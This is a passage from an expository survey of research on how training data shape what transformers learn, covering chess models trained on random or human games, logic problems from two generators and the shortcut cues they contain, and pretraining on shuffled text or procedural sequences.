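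Against the random opponent, with next-token training, the random-trained model made an illegal move in 9.3 percent of games and the Lichess model in 4.9 percent, but the random-trained model's games were more than twice as long. The per-move rates were almost equal, at about one illegal move in 570 for the random-trained model and one in 510 for the Lichess model. With training on all legal moves, both models' games lasted about 131 moves beyond the opening, and the random-trained model made an illegal move in 6.2 percent of games, compared with 15.1 percent for the Lichess model.

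Random training therefore had an advantage when the loss rewarded the same thing for both models and the games reached unusual positions. Under ordinary training, the Lichess model offset this disadvantage by concentrating its probability on a few good moves, which are legal, and by finishing games quickly. It could do this without having learned the full set of legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the true legal moves with the moves to which each model gave at least 1 percent probability, and the random-trained models did better on this measure. But the measure, like the taxi scores, depends on a cut-off and penalizes accurate forecasts of human play.

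### Whether the probed board drives the predictions

The board-confusing opponent was meant to exploit the model's internal representation of the board. If the model chose its moves from the board that a probe reads, positions that confuse the probe should also produce illegal moves. The opponent made the probe's readings much less accurate, but against several models it caused fewer failures than the cooperative opponent, which doesn't try to cause any.

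Balogh and Jelasity give further reason to doubt that the probed board matters. When they trained the probe together with the Lichess model, the share of squares that the probe read correctly rose from 97.0 to 100.0 percent. But the share of legal moves stayed almost the same, at 99.83 percent compared with 99.85, and the look-ahead opponent still made the model fail in about 35 percent of games.

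Second, they calculated the direction in which the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the probe's answer, and the direction that would improve the next-token prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles in every model, which suggests that the two tasks use separate parts of the activations.

Third, they examined the illegal moves that the board-confusing opponent provoked. If the model had misread the board as the probe did, these moves should have been legal on the probe's board. Only 19.3 percent of the next-token Lichess model's illegal moves were legal on that board, and only 14.4 percent for the model trained on 10 million random games.

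This appears to contradict earlier interventions, such as Karvonen's, in which a piece was erased from a chess model's internal board and the model mostly stopped generating moves for it. But Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, while the earlier edits changed layers where the model could still use the board to choose a move. Karvonen found the board most readable about three quarters of the way through the network. By the last layer, a model may already have chosen its move, and any board still there could be left over from earlier computation.

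The right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so we would expect this result whenever the last layer stores the board and the next move separately, even if earlier layers used one to compute the other. Work by Chawla and colleagues also suggests that angles are a poor guide to causes. They trained models on two variants of Othello at once, then edited the models' internal board for one variant using directions from a probe trained on the other. These edits worked almost as well as edits made with the variant's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

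The illegal moves are ambiguous as well. A model could represent the board correctly but apply a rule wrongly, for instance by choosing a move that exposes its king to check. Such a move is illegal on both the real board and the board decoded by the probe, even though the model used the board to choose it.

Editing the board representations in the middle layers of these 24 models would be a more direct test. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a useful precaution for such edits in Othello, which is to use only target boards that are possible in the game and that change the set of legal moves, so a model can't pass by ignoring the edit.

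### Giving the model the board

A model that receives only moves can make mistakes because it tracks the board incorrectly or because it hasn't learned the rules. Giving the model the board is one way to separate these causes. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from Lichess games. Each input was a written description of the position, and the target was the move that the engine Stockfish judged best.

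The training data excluded all positions that require an unusual promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. On ordinary positions, the trained model chose only legal moves. The next table shows its results on kinds of positions that were absent from training.

| Unfamiliar positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Puzzles with unusual promoted pieces | 99.6% |
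| More pieces of one kind than a game starts with | 97.2% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% |
| Up to 15 white knights and four white rooks | 90.2% |

On the unusual puzzles, the model made only four illegal moves, each of which exposed its own king by moving a pinned piece. It handled the other 338 positions with pinned pieces correctly.

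This model was trained on a highly strategic target, a single strong move for each position, yet it learned the rules well enough to apply them to boards absent from its training. So a loss that rewards good moves doesn't prevent a model from learning most of the rules. The results also suggest that having to track the board causes some of the Lichess model's trouble after random openings. They don't show how much, because Mészáros and colleagues used a larger model and a different kind of unfamiliar position. An error rate of about 3 percent per move would also lead to at least one error in most full games, so knowledge of the rules can be a weak point too.

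### Predicting the exact position

Walker and Lyons tested board tracking separately from move choice. Their models receive a list of moves and must give the complete position after each one. The answer has 75 parts, 64 of which are the contents of the squares. The others record whose turn it is, which castling moves are still available, whether an en passant pawn capture is possible, the current turn number, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for draws. A position counts as correct only if all 75 parts are right.

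This removes strategy from the loss even more completely than the all-legal-moves objective does. All 10 million training games came from Lichess, so any weakness on random games comes from the training games, not from a reward for predicting human moves.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent network keeps a summary of the game so far and updates it after each move, while a transformer can look back at every earlier move. Each network came in four sizes. They tested the networks on three sets of 10,000 games: new human games, full-length random games, and the same random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The table shows the share of exactly correct positions.

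| Network | Parameters | Human games | Random games, human length | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.1 million | 26.69% | 12.38% | 2.63% |
| | 7.8 million | 74.44% | 39.10% | 8.58% |
| | 18.1 million | 99.86% | 92.51% | 59.45% |
| | 36.7 million | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 3.1 million | 41.23% | 19.44% | 4.14% |
| | 8.0 million | 96.57% | 74.65% | 33.16% |
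| | 18.6 million | 99.85% | 94.40% | 70.85% |
| | 38.2 million | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 3.3 million | 51.97% | 26.47% | 5.66% |
| | 8.7 million | 98.13% | 81.62% | 33.31% |
| | 21.0 million | 99.94% | 97.52% | 68.78% |
| | 43.3 million | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3.2 million | 49.47% | 23.68% | 5.05% |
| | 7.7 million | 99.12% | 88.43% | 36.15% |
| | 16.9 million | 99.93% | 98.06% | 56.88% |
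| | 35.1 million | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

From about 18 million parameters on, the four networks perform almost identically on human games, but they still differ on random games of the same length. From the second-smallest size on, the gap in error rate between human games and random games of equal length shrinks in percentage points as the networks grow, but the ratio between the two error rates rises. The second-smallest transformer makes about 2.4 times as many errors on these random games as on human games, and the largest makes more than 50 times as many.

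Counting whole games makes the difference easier to see. The largest transformer got every position right in 99.6 percent of human games, compared with 76.6 percent of random games of the same length. The largest Mamba-3 network did so in 99.8 percent of human games and 89.4 percent of random games.

Walker and Lyons ruled out two simple explanations for the gap: unknown tokens in the random games and memorization of the human ones. All 1,968 different moves in the random games also occur in the training games. About 17 percent of the move sequences in the human test set also appear in training, but on the rest the four largest networks still got at least 99.93 percent of positions right. They did equally well on board positions absent from training. The networks can therefore track new human games, but some of what they learned depends on the positions being the kind that people reach.

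In some cases, the choice of network matters as much as the data. With about 8 million parameters and the same training games, the transformer got 39 percent of positions right on random games of human length, while Gated DeltaNet got 88 percent. With only the transformer's results, one could easily have blamed human games for a failure that Gated DeltaNet mostly avoids.

### Why the random games had to be cut

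Random moves rarely lead to checkmate, so random games last much longer than human ones. The human test games averaged 69 moves, and the full-length random games averaged 328. The score is an average over all positions, so the score on random games depends mostly on stages that few human games reach. A low score on random games could mean that the network can't track unfamiliar positions, or that it can't handle long games.

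To separate the two, Walker and Lyons went through the human games from longest to shortest, matched each with the shortest unused random game that was at least as long, and cut the random game to the same length. Both sets then had exactly 689,713 moves. The method isn't perfectly neutral, since a random game that ended early can only be matched with a short human one, but it used every random game once.

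The largest Gated DeltaNet ranks second of the four on games of human length, with 98.71 percent, but last on full-length games, with 61.19 percent. Most of that drop comes from errors in the move counters. On the full-length games, it got all 64 squares right in 87.4 percent of positions, more than the transformer or SLiCE, but it got both move counters right in only 65.9 percent. Human games seldom reach the 150th turn, so the network had little practice at writing move numbers that high.

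Accuracy can drop suddenly as full-length games go on. Gated DeltaNet got 86.8 percent of positions exactly right between moves 160 and 180, but only 13.2 percent between moves 240 and 260. The transformer was still at 72.8 percent between moves 240 and 260, and fell to almost zero after 400 moves. Between moves 500 and 520, none of the four networks got any position exactly right, though each still got more than 93 percent of the individual parts right.

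For games of equal length, the gap between human and random play is 1.25 percentage points. Without the matched games, a reader would have compared 99.96 percent with 61.19 percent and attributed nearly 39 points to the difference between human and random play. Some of the 1.25 points may come from random positions being harder for a network to track, whatever its training. Measuring that would require training the same networks on random games and testing them on both kinds, which Walker and Lyons didn't do.

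## Logic problems generated in two different ways

Random data have surface statistics too, including the random games and random walks in the Othello and taxi comparisons, which were supposedly neutral and contained little besides the rules. Logic problems show this clearly because a computer can generate them at random in more than one way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated two large collections of problems that follow the same rules of logic. A model trained on either collection solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but failed on many problems from the other collection.

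### Facts, rules and a query

Each problem in their set, called SimpleLogic, has some facts, some rules and a query. The model must answer whether the facts and rules prove the query. Here is a small problem adapted from one of theirs:

- Facts: B, C.
- Rules: if A and B, then D; if B, then E; if B and C, then F; if E and F, then G.

A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It applies each rule whose conditions are all known, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round proves E and F, and the second proves G. Nothing proves A or D, so they count as false. The query G has a depth of 2 because its proof takes two rounds. For a false query, depth measures how far back one must trace the rules before every possible proof fails.

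The real problems use 5 to 30 adjectives instead of letters, as in "Alice is tender", and the meanings of the words don't matter. A problem has at most four rules per adjective, each rule has one to three conditions, and depths run from 0 to 6.

Zhang and colleagues used BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once. It answered each problem true or false instead of predicting the next item. They first chose parameters by hand to prove that BERT can represent forward chaining. In their construction, the first layer turns each rule into a list of numbers with places for three conditions and a conclusion. Each place identifies an adjective and records whether it has been proved. Rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true.

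In every later layer, attention lets each condition find conclusions about the same adjective and copy their truth value. Attention is never perfectly sharp, so the copied value lies between 0.8 and 1 for a proved condition and between 0 and 0.2 for an unproved one. The layer adds up the three values to get a sum s and computes

10 [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. Otherwise, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Each layer therefore performs one round of forward chaining, and a model with n layers can solve any problem up to depth n − 2. The 12-layer version solved every problem up to depth 10. So a failure at depth 6 can't be caused by BERT being too small, though the proof doesn't show whether training would find such parameters.

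### Rules first or labels first

Zhang and colleagues decided against seeking neutral data by giving every possible problem the same chance, because over 99.99 percent of the problems would then have the maximum size, 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Thirty adjectives allow about 120,000 different rules. If the same rules in a different order count as a different problem, each added rule multiplies the number of possible problems by roughly 120,000, so the largest problems vastly outnumber all the others. The training data would contain hardly any short problems. A model could also still use surface statistics, because even among problems of maximum size the number of facts helps predict the answer.

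Zhang and colleagues wrote two generators. The rules-first generator chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules a problem will have, then draws the facts, rules and query at random. It computes the answer last, by forward chaining.

The labels-first generator arranges the adjectives in levels and randomly labels each one true or false before it creates any rules. The true adjectives on the lowest level become the facts. Every adjective above that level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same label as it does, so each true adjective has a proof. The generator then adds random rules, but rejects any that would prove a false adjective from true ones.

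Both generators can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, including the small one above. They differ only in how often they produce each problem.

### Testing each model on both kinds

Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems of each kind, 80,000 at every depth, and trained one BERT model on each collection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
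|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

The model trained on rules-first problems handled short proofs of both kinds but was close to guessing on labels-first problems at depth 6. The model trained on labels-first problems failed at a much lower depth, scoring 53.0 percent on rules-first problems at depth 2. The amount of data can't explain these gaps because the two collections are the same size, whereas it could explain the gap in the original Othello comparison.

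The model's score then rises with depth, though this is probably not a real recovery. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) reports how many queries are true at each depth. Among rules-first problems, the share of false queries rises from about 20 percent at depth 0 to 76 percent at depth 6. Always answering "false" would therefore score 76 percent at depth 6, higher than the model's 69.2 percent.

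Enström and colleagues also repeated the BERT experiment with the same settings. The overall pattern held, and the model trained on rules-first problems scored 50.0 percent on labels-first problems at depth 6. But some individual scores changed a lot. The model trained on labels-first problems scored 92.5 percent on rules-first problems at depth 1, up from 66.9 percent in the original experiment. Individual scores in the table are therefore much less reliable than the overall pattern.

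Zhang and colleagues next trained BERT on a mixture of both kinds of problems, and it scored 95.6 percent on the mixture at depth 6. They then changed the labels-first generator slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs. The model trained on the mixture was not reliable on these new problems, scoring 80.3 percent at depth 3 and 55.2 percent at depth 6.

### The number of rules as a cue

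Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to surface statistics that help predict the answer, which we can call cues. The simplest cue is the number of rules. The query is true in 49.9 percent of rules-first problems with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80, so a model could answer most 80-rule problems correctly from their length alone.

This cue follows from logic, because adding a rule can make an unproved statement provable but can never make a provable statement unprovable. In the small problem, adding "if B, then D" makes D true, but no added rule could make G false. So with the same adjectives and facts, problems with more rules tend to have more true statements, however the rules are drawn. Zhang and colleagues found this tendency in both generators and under uniform sampling, though its exact shape differed.

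The number of facts is also a cue. So is the average length of the rules, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Cues like these can reverse between generators. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured them in their own versions of the two collections. The number of facts had a correlation with a true answer of 0.12 in rules-first problems and −0.17 in labels-first ones. For the ratio of rules to facts, the correlation was −0.14 in rules-first problems and 0.44 in labels-first ones. A model that learned to rely on either cue in one kind of problem would be misled by it in the other.

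To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced rules-first collection. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded problems until about half of the remaining queries were true. They kept the total number of problems and the distribution of their lengths the same, so they had to generate ten times as many problems to choose from. The table shows accuracy at depth 6.

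| Trained on | Rules-first | Balanced rules-first | Labels-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rules-first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the first model's drop from 95.5 to 88.3 percent to its use of the number of rules. But balanced problems may also be a little harder, which would explain part of the drop. Even the model trained on them scored 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary problems. The improvement on labels-first problems, from 57.3 to 68.1 percent, is better evidence that the cue had interfered with learning. When Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment, balancing raised this score from 50.0 to 57.2 percent. Most of the gap remained in both experiments.

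The number of problems one must generate grows quickly as one removes more cues this way. If a share p of some group of problems has the rarer answer, getting N balanced problems from that group requires generating about N/(2p). Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 9.2 percent of the queries are false, so one must generate more than 5N problems. Fixing the average rule length as well leaves 2.5 percent false, which raises the number to 20N. Fixing the number of rules too leaves 0.9 percent false, which raises it to about 56N. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could remove all the cues from such data.

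Editing problems is more efficient than discarding them. Vompa and Tammet made a nearly identical copy of each problem with the opposite answer, for instance by replacing a rule the proof needed with a harmless one that had the same conclusion. This only doubled the data and cut the correlation between the number of rules and a true answer from 0.28 to 0.02 in the rules-first collection. They acknowledge that more complicated cues may remain.

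### Training on the steps of a proof

A random Othello game gives a model up to 60 moves to predict, whereas a SimpleLogic problem gives BERT one true-or-false answer. Such sparse feedback could make a model especially likely to rely on cues, so Enström and colleagues tried training one on the proofs as well as the answers. They used BART, a transformer about the size of BERT that can also write text.

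The models still generalized poorly from one kind of problem to the other when they wrote out a whole proof before the answer. At depth 6, the model trained on rules-first problems scored 78.1 percent on rules-first problems and 63.4 percent on labels-first ones. The model trained on labels-first problems answered "false" too often on deep rules-first problems, and at depth 6 it correctly labeled only about 3 percent of the true queries.

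BART did far better when it wrote one proof step at a time. It chose a rule that could apply next, and an ordinary computer program applied the rule, updated the list of facts and returned the problem to BART. Total accuracy was above 99.8 percent for every combination of training and test collections. The total number of rules is little help in predicting which rule applies next, so that cue was no longer much use. But BART also no longer had to track the facts itself, and splitting the proofs into steps produced almost 4 million training examples. BART could therefore learn to find an applicable rule under either generator, which is an easier task than carrying out the whole proof.

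### The test repeated in 2026

BERT was already an old design in 2022. Vompa and Tammet repeated the test with small transformers based on the newer Llama 3 design, trained from scratch on 700,000 rules-first problems. They balanced true and false answers at every depth, so guessing scores 50 percent. Some models answered directly, and others first wrote out the forward-chaining steps, this time without help from a program.

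They also tried three changes to the training. They added the near-twins described above, let the model attend to the whole problem in both directions, and trained the same model to answer both directly and with written steps. The table gives average accuracy over depths 0 to 6. The last column uses a modified labels-first generator similar to Zhang and colleagues' third generator.

| Model, trained only on rules-first problems | Rules-first | Labels-first | Modified labels-first |
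|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no changes, 8 layers | 87.9% | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| Written steps, no changes, 8 layers | 95.4% | 81.1% | 93.2% |
| Direct answers, all changes, 8 layers | 98.4% | 85.7% | 96.9% |
| Written steps, all changes, 8 layers | 99.9% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Direct answers, all changes, 128 layers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Models given ordinary training on answers alone still showed the failure in 2026. Vompa and Tammet eliminated it within the trained range of depths by changing the training and adding enough layers, even though their models never saw a labels-first problem during training. At depths 7 to 12, which were also absent from training, the 128-layer model got 93.2 percent of labels-first problems right when answering directly and 98.3 percent with written steps.

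The larger models also seem to do something like forward chaining. Vompa and Tammet used a probe to check whether each statement's provability could be read from the activations, and found that it could be read more clearly across the whole problem as they added layers. In an 8-layer model, when every rule had one condition, the answer to a problem of depth d emerged after about log₂ d layers. That would fit a shortcut that merges "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C", which is still valid logic. With three conditions per rule, the answer took about d layers to emerge, as it would with forward chaining. The evidence is correlational because they did not edit the activations to see whether the answers changed.

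### Limited training or no reasoning

Zhang and colleagues argue that the correct procedure for solving the problems is the same whichever generator produced them, so a model that fails on problems from one generator has not learned to reason. Limited training could partly explain such a failure, depending on what about the training was limited.

Longer training hardly helped. When Vompa and Tammet trained the 8-layer model with all three changes for 15, 30 and 60 passes, its direct answers to labels-first problems were right 85.7, 84.0 and 87.2 percent of the time. Adding layers without training on written steps didn't help either. Accuracy was 65.6 percent with 8 layers, 53.9 percent with 16 and 61.6 percent with 32. BERT also had almost perfect scores on its own kind of problem, so reducing its loss further would have done little to change its method.

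Changing the training made a large difference. Training on written steps improved direct answers the most, even though the model wrote no steps when giving them. Including near-twins, with the total number of problems held equal, also raised accuracy on labels-first problems from 76.9 to 85.1 percent, averaged over three runs. The runs varied too much to be sure of that gain, but a similar one at depths 7 to 12 was more consistent.

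By contrast, adding near-twins to the ordinary direct-answer model's training data cut its accuracy on its own kind of problem from 87.9 to 55.7 percent, little better than guessing. Vompa and Tammet suggest that without the cues, the model had nothing simple enough to start learning from. If so, much of the original 87.9 percent came from cues. But near-twins also make training harder in general, so the original model probably depended on the cues less than the size of the fall suggests.

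Experiments on finding paths through graphs (networks of points) also suggest that the training data were at fault. This task is equivalent to finding a proof when every rule has one condition. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a transformer trained on simple random graphs did badly when the goal was several steps away, because such cases were rare in its training data. A model of the same design was almost perfect on all three kinds of test graph when its training graphs were built so that shortcuts did not work and every distance to the goal appeared equally often. Larger graphs were still harder to learn, and adding parameters to the model did not solve that.

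The rarity of deep proofs can't be the main explanation for BERT's failure, because Zhang and colleagues included equal numbers of problems at every depth. They had to balance the depths deliberately because deep proofs become exponentially rarer when rules are drawn at random. Such balancing can itself create a cue. Vompa and Tammet found that balancing false queries by tracing back from the query leaves most of them in problems where forward chaining soon runs out of new conclusions, so a long chain of conclusions suggests that the query is true.

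Models can also fail reasoning tests on unfamiliar problems for reasons that have little to do with logic. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out proofs for similar rules-first problems, then replaced the symbols with ones absent from training. The models failed largely because training had made the internal vectors for all the unused symbols almost identical, so the models could hardly tell them apart. Making it easier to copy symbols, using more varied data, and freezing or resetting the vectors fixed the problem.

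After training on rules-first problems, BERT answered 96.0 percent of labels-first problems correctly at depth 3, which would be surprising if it only counted rules and facts. It had probably learned a method that works for short proofs, and relied more on cues as the proofs got longer.

Large language models show a similar gap between answering directly and writing out steps. Vompa and Tammet gave problems of both kinds to open models with about 30 billion parameters, without training them on either. On labels-first problems of depth 2 or more, the models did no better than chance when they answered directly. When it wrote out its steps, Qwen 3, one of the models, got more than 90 percent of each kind right.

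*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on SimpleLogic-style problems up to depth 11. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93 percent with ordinary words and about 65 percent when random characters replaced them. GPT-5 scored 100 percent on both. Although the problems all came from one generator, cues probably don't explain a perfect score, because they almost never fully determine the answer.

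## Meaningless sequences and scrambled text in language models

English has no complete set of rules like those of chess, so nobody can generate random English the way they can generate random legal chess games, or list every legal continuation of a sentence. Researchers instead alter the training data and measure how the model's performance changes.

One design removes structure from human text, for instance by shuffling the words in every sentence. If a model trained on the shuffled text still does well on a test, the test doesn't require the model to have learned that structure from the text. The opposite design trains a model first on meaningless, procedurally generated sequences and then on ordinary text. If the model then learns from text faster, it must have learned something useful from the sequences other than vocabulary or facts, which they don't contain.

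### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment with shuffled text in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides rather than predict the next word. This training is called masked language modelling. Researchers first pretrain such a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples of one task.

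The pretraining text was 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles. For one model, a program shuffled the words within each sentence so that none kept its place. For other models, the program kept runs of two, three or four words intact and shuffled the runs. Another model learned from words drawn at random according to their frequency, so its text didn't preserve which words occur together.

Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on unshuffled examples. The table shows results for two of the fine-tuning tasks and for a grammar test that involved no fine-tuning.

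| Pretraining text | Does one sentence imply another? | Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? | Is the verb singular or plural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 86.1% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled runs of four words | 83.8% | 94.3% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled words | 82.6% | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 71.9% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| No pretraining | 65.7% | 56.6% | |

Shuffling the words in RoBERTa's pretraining data lowered scores by only 3.3 percentage points on average over seven tasks. Such averages can overstate what a model learned in pretraining, because a network without any pretraining already scores 82 percent on one of the tasks. But even when gains were measured relative to an unpretrained network, pretraining on shuffled words gave at least 70 percent of the benefit of ordinary pretraining on each task. Sinha and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa's success came largely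 from learning which words occur together.

But the fine-tuning examples had normal word order, so the models could have learned about order then. To check, the researchers also shuffled the fine-tuning examples and tested the models on ordinary sentences. Accuracy barely fell on two tasks, which evidently depend little on word order. It fell noticeably on the others, including the comparison of sentences with similar words, so for those tasks the models had learned word order from the fine-tuning examples.

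The syntax tests gave conflicting results. In one, a nonlinear probe had to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. It was right for 80.4 percent of words after ordinary pretraining, 69.3 percent after pretraining on shuffled words, and 74.2 percent after pretraining on random words, which contain no grammar. The probe was trained on more than 12,000 correctly analysed sentences, so much of its score probably reflects that training rather than the model's pretraining.

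The verb test in the table avoids this problem because it involves no further training. It hides the verb in a sentence such as "The paintings in the hall are old" and checks whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Guessing would score 50 percent. Accuracy fell from 91.2 to 59.0 percent with pretraining on shuffled words, a drop that did not show up in the fine-tuned tasks. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliarity, since the model pretrained on shuffled words had never been trained on a sentence in normal order.

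### Word order that survived the shuffling

A year later, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffled text still contained information about word order. RoBERTa splits uncommon words into pieces, and the shuffling happened before this step, so the pieces of a word such as "unhelpful" stayed together in the right order. From them the model could learn that neighbouring positions are related.

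Short sentences also kept some of their order. The only two ways to move every word in a three-word sentence ABC are BCA and CAB, and each keeps a pair of neighbours together. Even shuffling after the split left a faint signal, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so a word gives some information about how far away the end of the sentence is. Ravishankar and colleagues confirmed this by training small models on random text. The models learned something about position when word frequencies differed between short and long sentences, but not when all sentences used the same frequencies.

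They also trained a linear probe on the original models to decide which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. With 2,000 training examples, the probe was right 81.5 percent of the time for the model pretrained on ordinary text and 66.0 percent for the one pretrained on shuffled words. It was right about half the time for a model with no information about position. Shuffling had therefore weakened word order in the training text without removing it, so the 3.3-point loss understates what a model would lose if its training text had no order at all.

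The choice of tasks mattered even more. Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points on two further tasks, much as before, but by 8.1 points on a group of more context-sensitive ones. One of these is to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The reader has to know who did the explaining, and in English that depends on word order. On WinoGrande, a large collection of such puzzles, accuracy fell from 62.9 to 55.7 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over chance. WinoGrande was filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from word associations, which is probably why the loss is so clear there.

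A small drop in performance after shuffling thus mainly shows how little the test depends on word order. It doesn't mean that a model pretrained on ordinary text ignores word order, and the verb test suggests the opposite. Results for masked models also may not carry over to models that predict the next word. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), shuffling the words before the one to be predicted steeply raised the loss of next-word models trained on ordinary text, so these models clearly were using the order.

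### Sorting, copying and brackets before text

Jiang and colleagues used the opposite design. They trained transformers on procedural data in a first stage and compared them with identical transformers that skipped that stage. The simplest sequences consist of an input and an output, and the model learns to predict the output.

| Kind of sequence | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
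| Reverse | 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 |
| Sort | 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 |
| Remove repeats | 1 2 2 | 1 2 |
| Merge two lists | 1 2 and 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Delete an item | 1 2 3, delete 2 | 1 3 |
| Stack (last in, first out) | add 1, 2 and 3, then remove one | 2 1 |

They also used two kinds of bracket sequence. In balanced brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ), each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. In crossing brackets, such as ( [ { ] ) }, every bracket must eventually close, but in any order. The last kind of sequence came from a cellular automaton.

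Jiang and colleagues first used tiny two-layer transformers and simple test tasks to find out what each kind teaches. In the retrieval task, the model receives 30 marker-value pairs, followed by one of the markers, and must give that marker's value. All models had the same amount of training on the task itself. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| First stage | Retrieval | Addition | Addition, digits reversed | Sorting |
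|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Balanced brackets, 4 types | 98.3% | 52.7% | 35.7% | 56.3% |
| Balanced brackets, 16 types | 96.9% | 87.8% | 83.5% | 95.5% |
| Crossing brackets, 4 types | 7.3% | 54.5% | 87.8% | 61.0% |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.1% | 76.9% |

The rise in retrieval, from 10 to 98 percent in the paper's summary, makes intuitive sense because retrieval and closing a bracket correctly both require a model to look back for a particular earlier item. But training on the same four types of bracket made the model much worse at sorting and at adding reversed numbers, so the first stage doesn't make a network better at everything. The 11.3 percent is only how far a network without the first stage got in 10,000 training steps, and it might have learned the task with more.

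### Savings in text, code and mathematics

For larger models, Jiang and colleagues used sequences based on merging, sorting and removing repeats, which had worked best on small collections of text and code. The savings below therefore come from these sequences, not from the balanced brackets behind the retrieval result. With about 2 million procedural tokens added, equal to 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the main training data, models clearly outperformed those trained without them in all three domains. The researchers then reduced the main data until the two groups performed equally well.

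| Main training data | Tokens in ordinary training | Procedural tokens added | Share of main data needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code with comments | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

For web text, each procedural token replaced about 140 tokens of text. These figures leave out the work of finding good sequences. They also make the change in the model look larger than it is, because late in training, much extra text lowers the loss only slightly. With 1.3 billion parameters, the first stage reduced perplexity on web text (e raised to the power of the loss) from 28.8 to 27.3. This lowered the loss by only about 0.05 nats, yet a model of this size could reach the ordinary model's loss with 66 percent of the text. It needed 82 million procedural tokens, each of which replaced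 about 26 tokens of text.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, earlier found a similar saving with crossing brackets. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 30 million bracket tokens and then on web text. It took 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the final loss that an ordinary model reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33 percent.

In smaller models, Hu and colleagues also tried a first stage of extra web text, with the same restart of the training schedule between stages. Brackets worked better, so neither the restart nor the additional training explains the gain. The choice of sequence made a large difference, and a first stage of strings repeated twice, such as 123123, was harmful at every length they tried.

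Later results are less consistent. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested bracket sequences on models of several European languages and reports many cases where they made the model worse, including a Danish model with 481 million parameters that did about 11 percent worse on the paper's measure. The effect on grammar is also in doubt. Hu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found that the first stage made models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) argues that the benefit remaining at larger scale is not a head start in grammar.

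### Ruling out simpler explanations

The first stage can help even if the model has not learned an operation such as looking up an earlier item. Training on almost anything changes the size of a network's weights and how its attention is distributed, and either change could make later training easier. Jiang and colleagues tested these possibilities on the small transformers.

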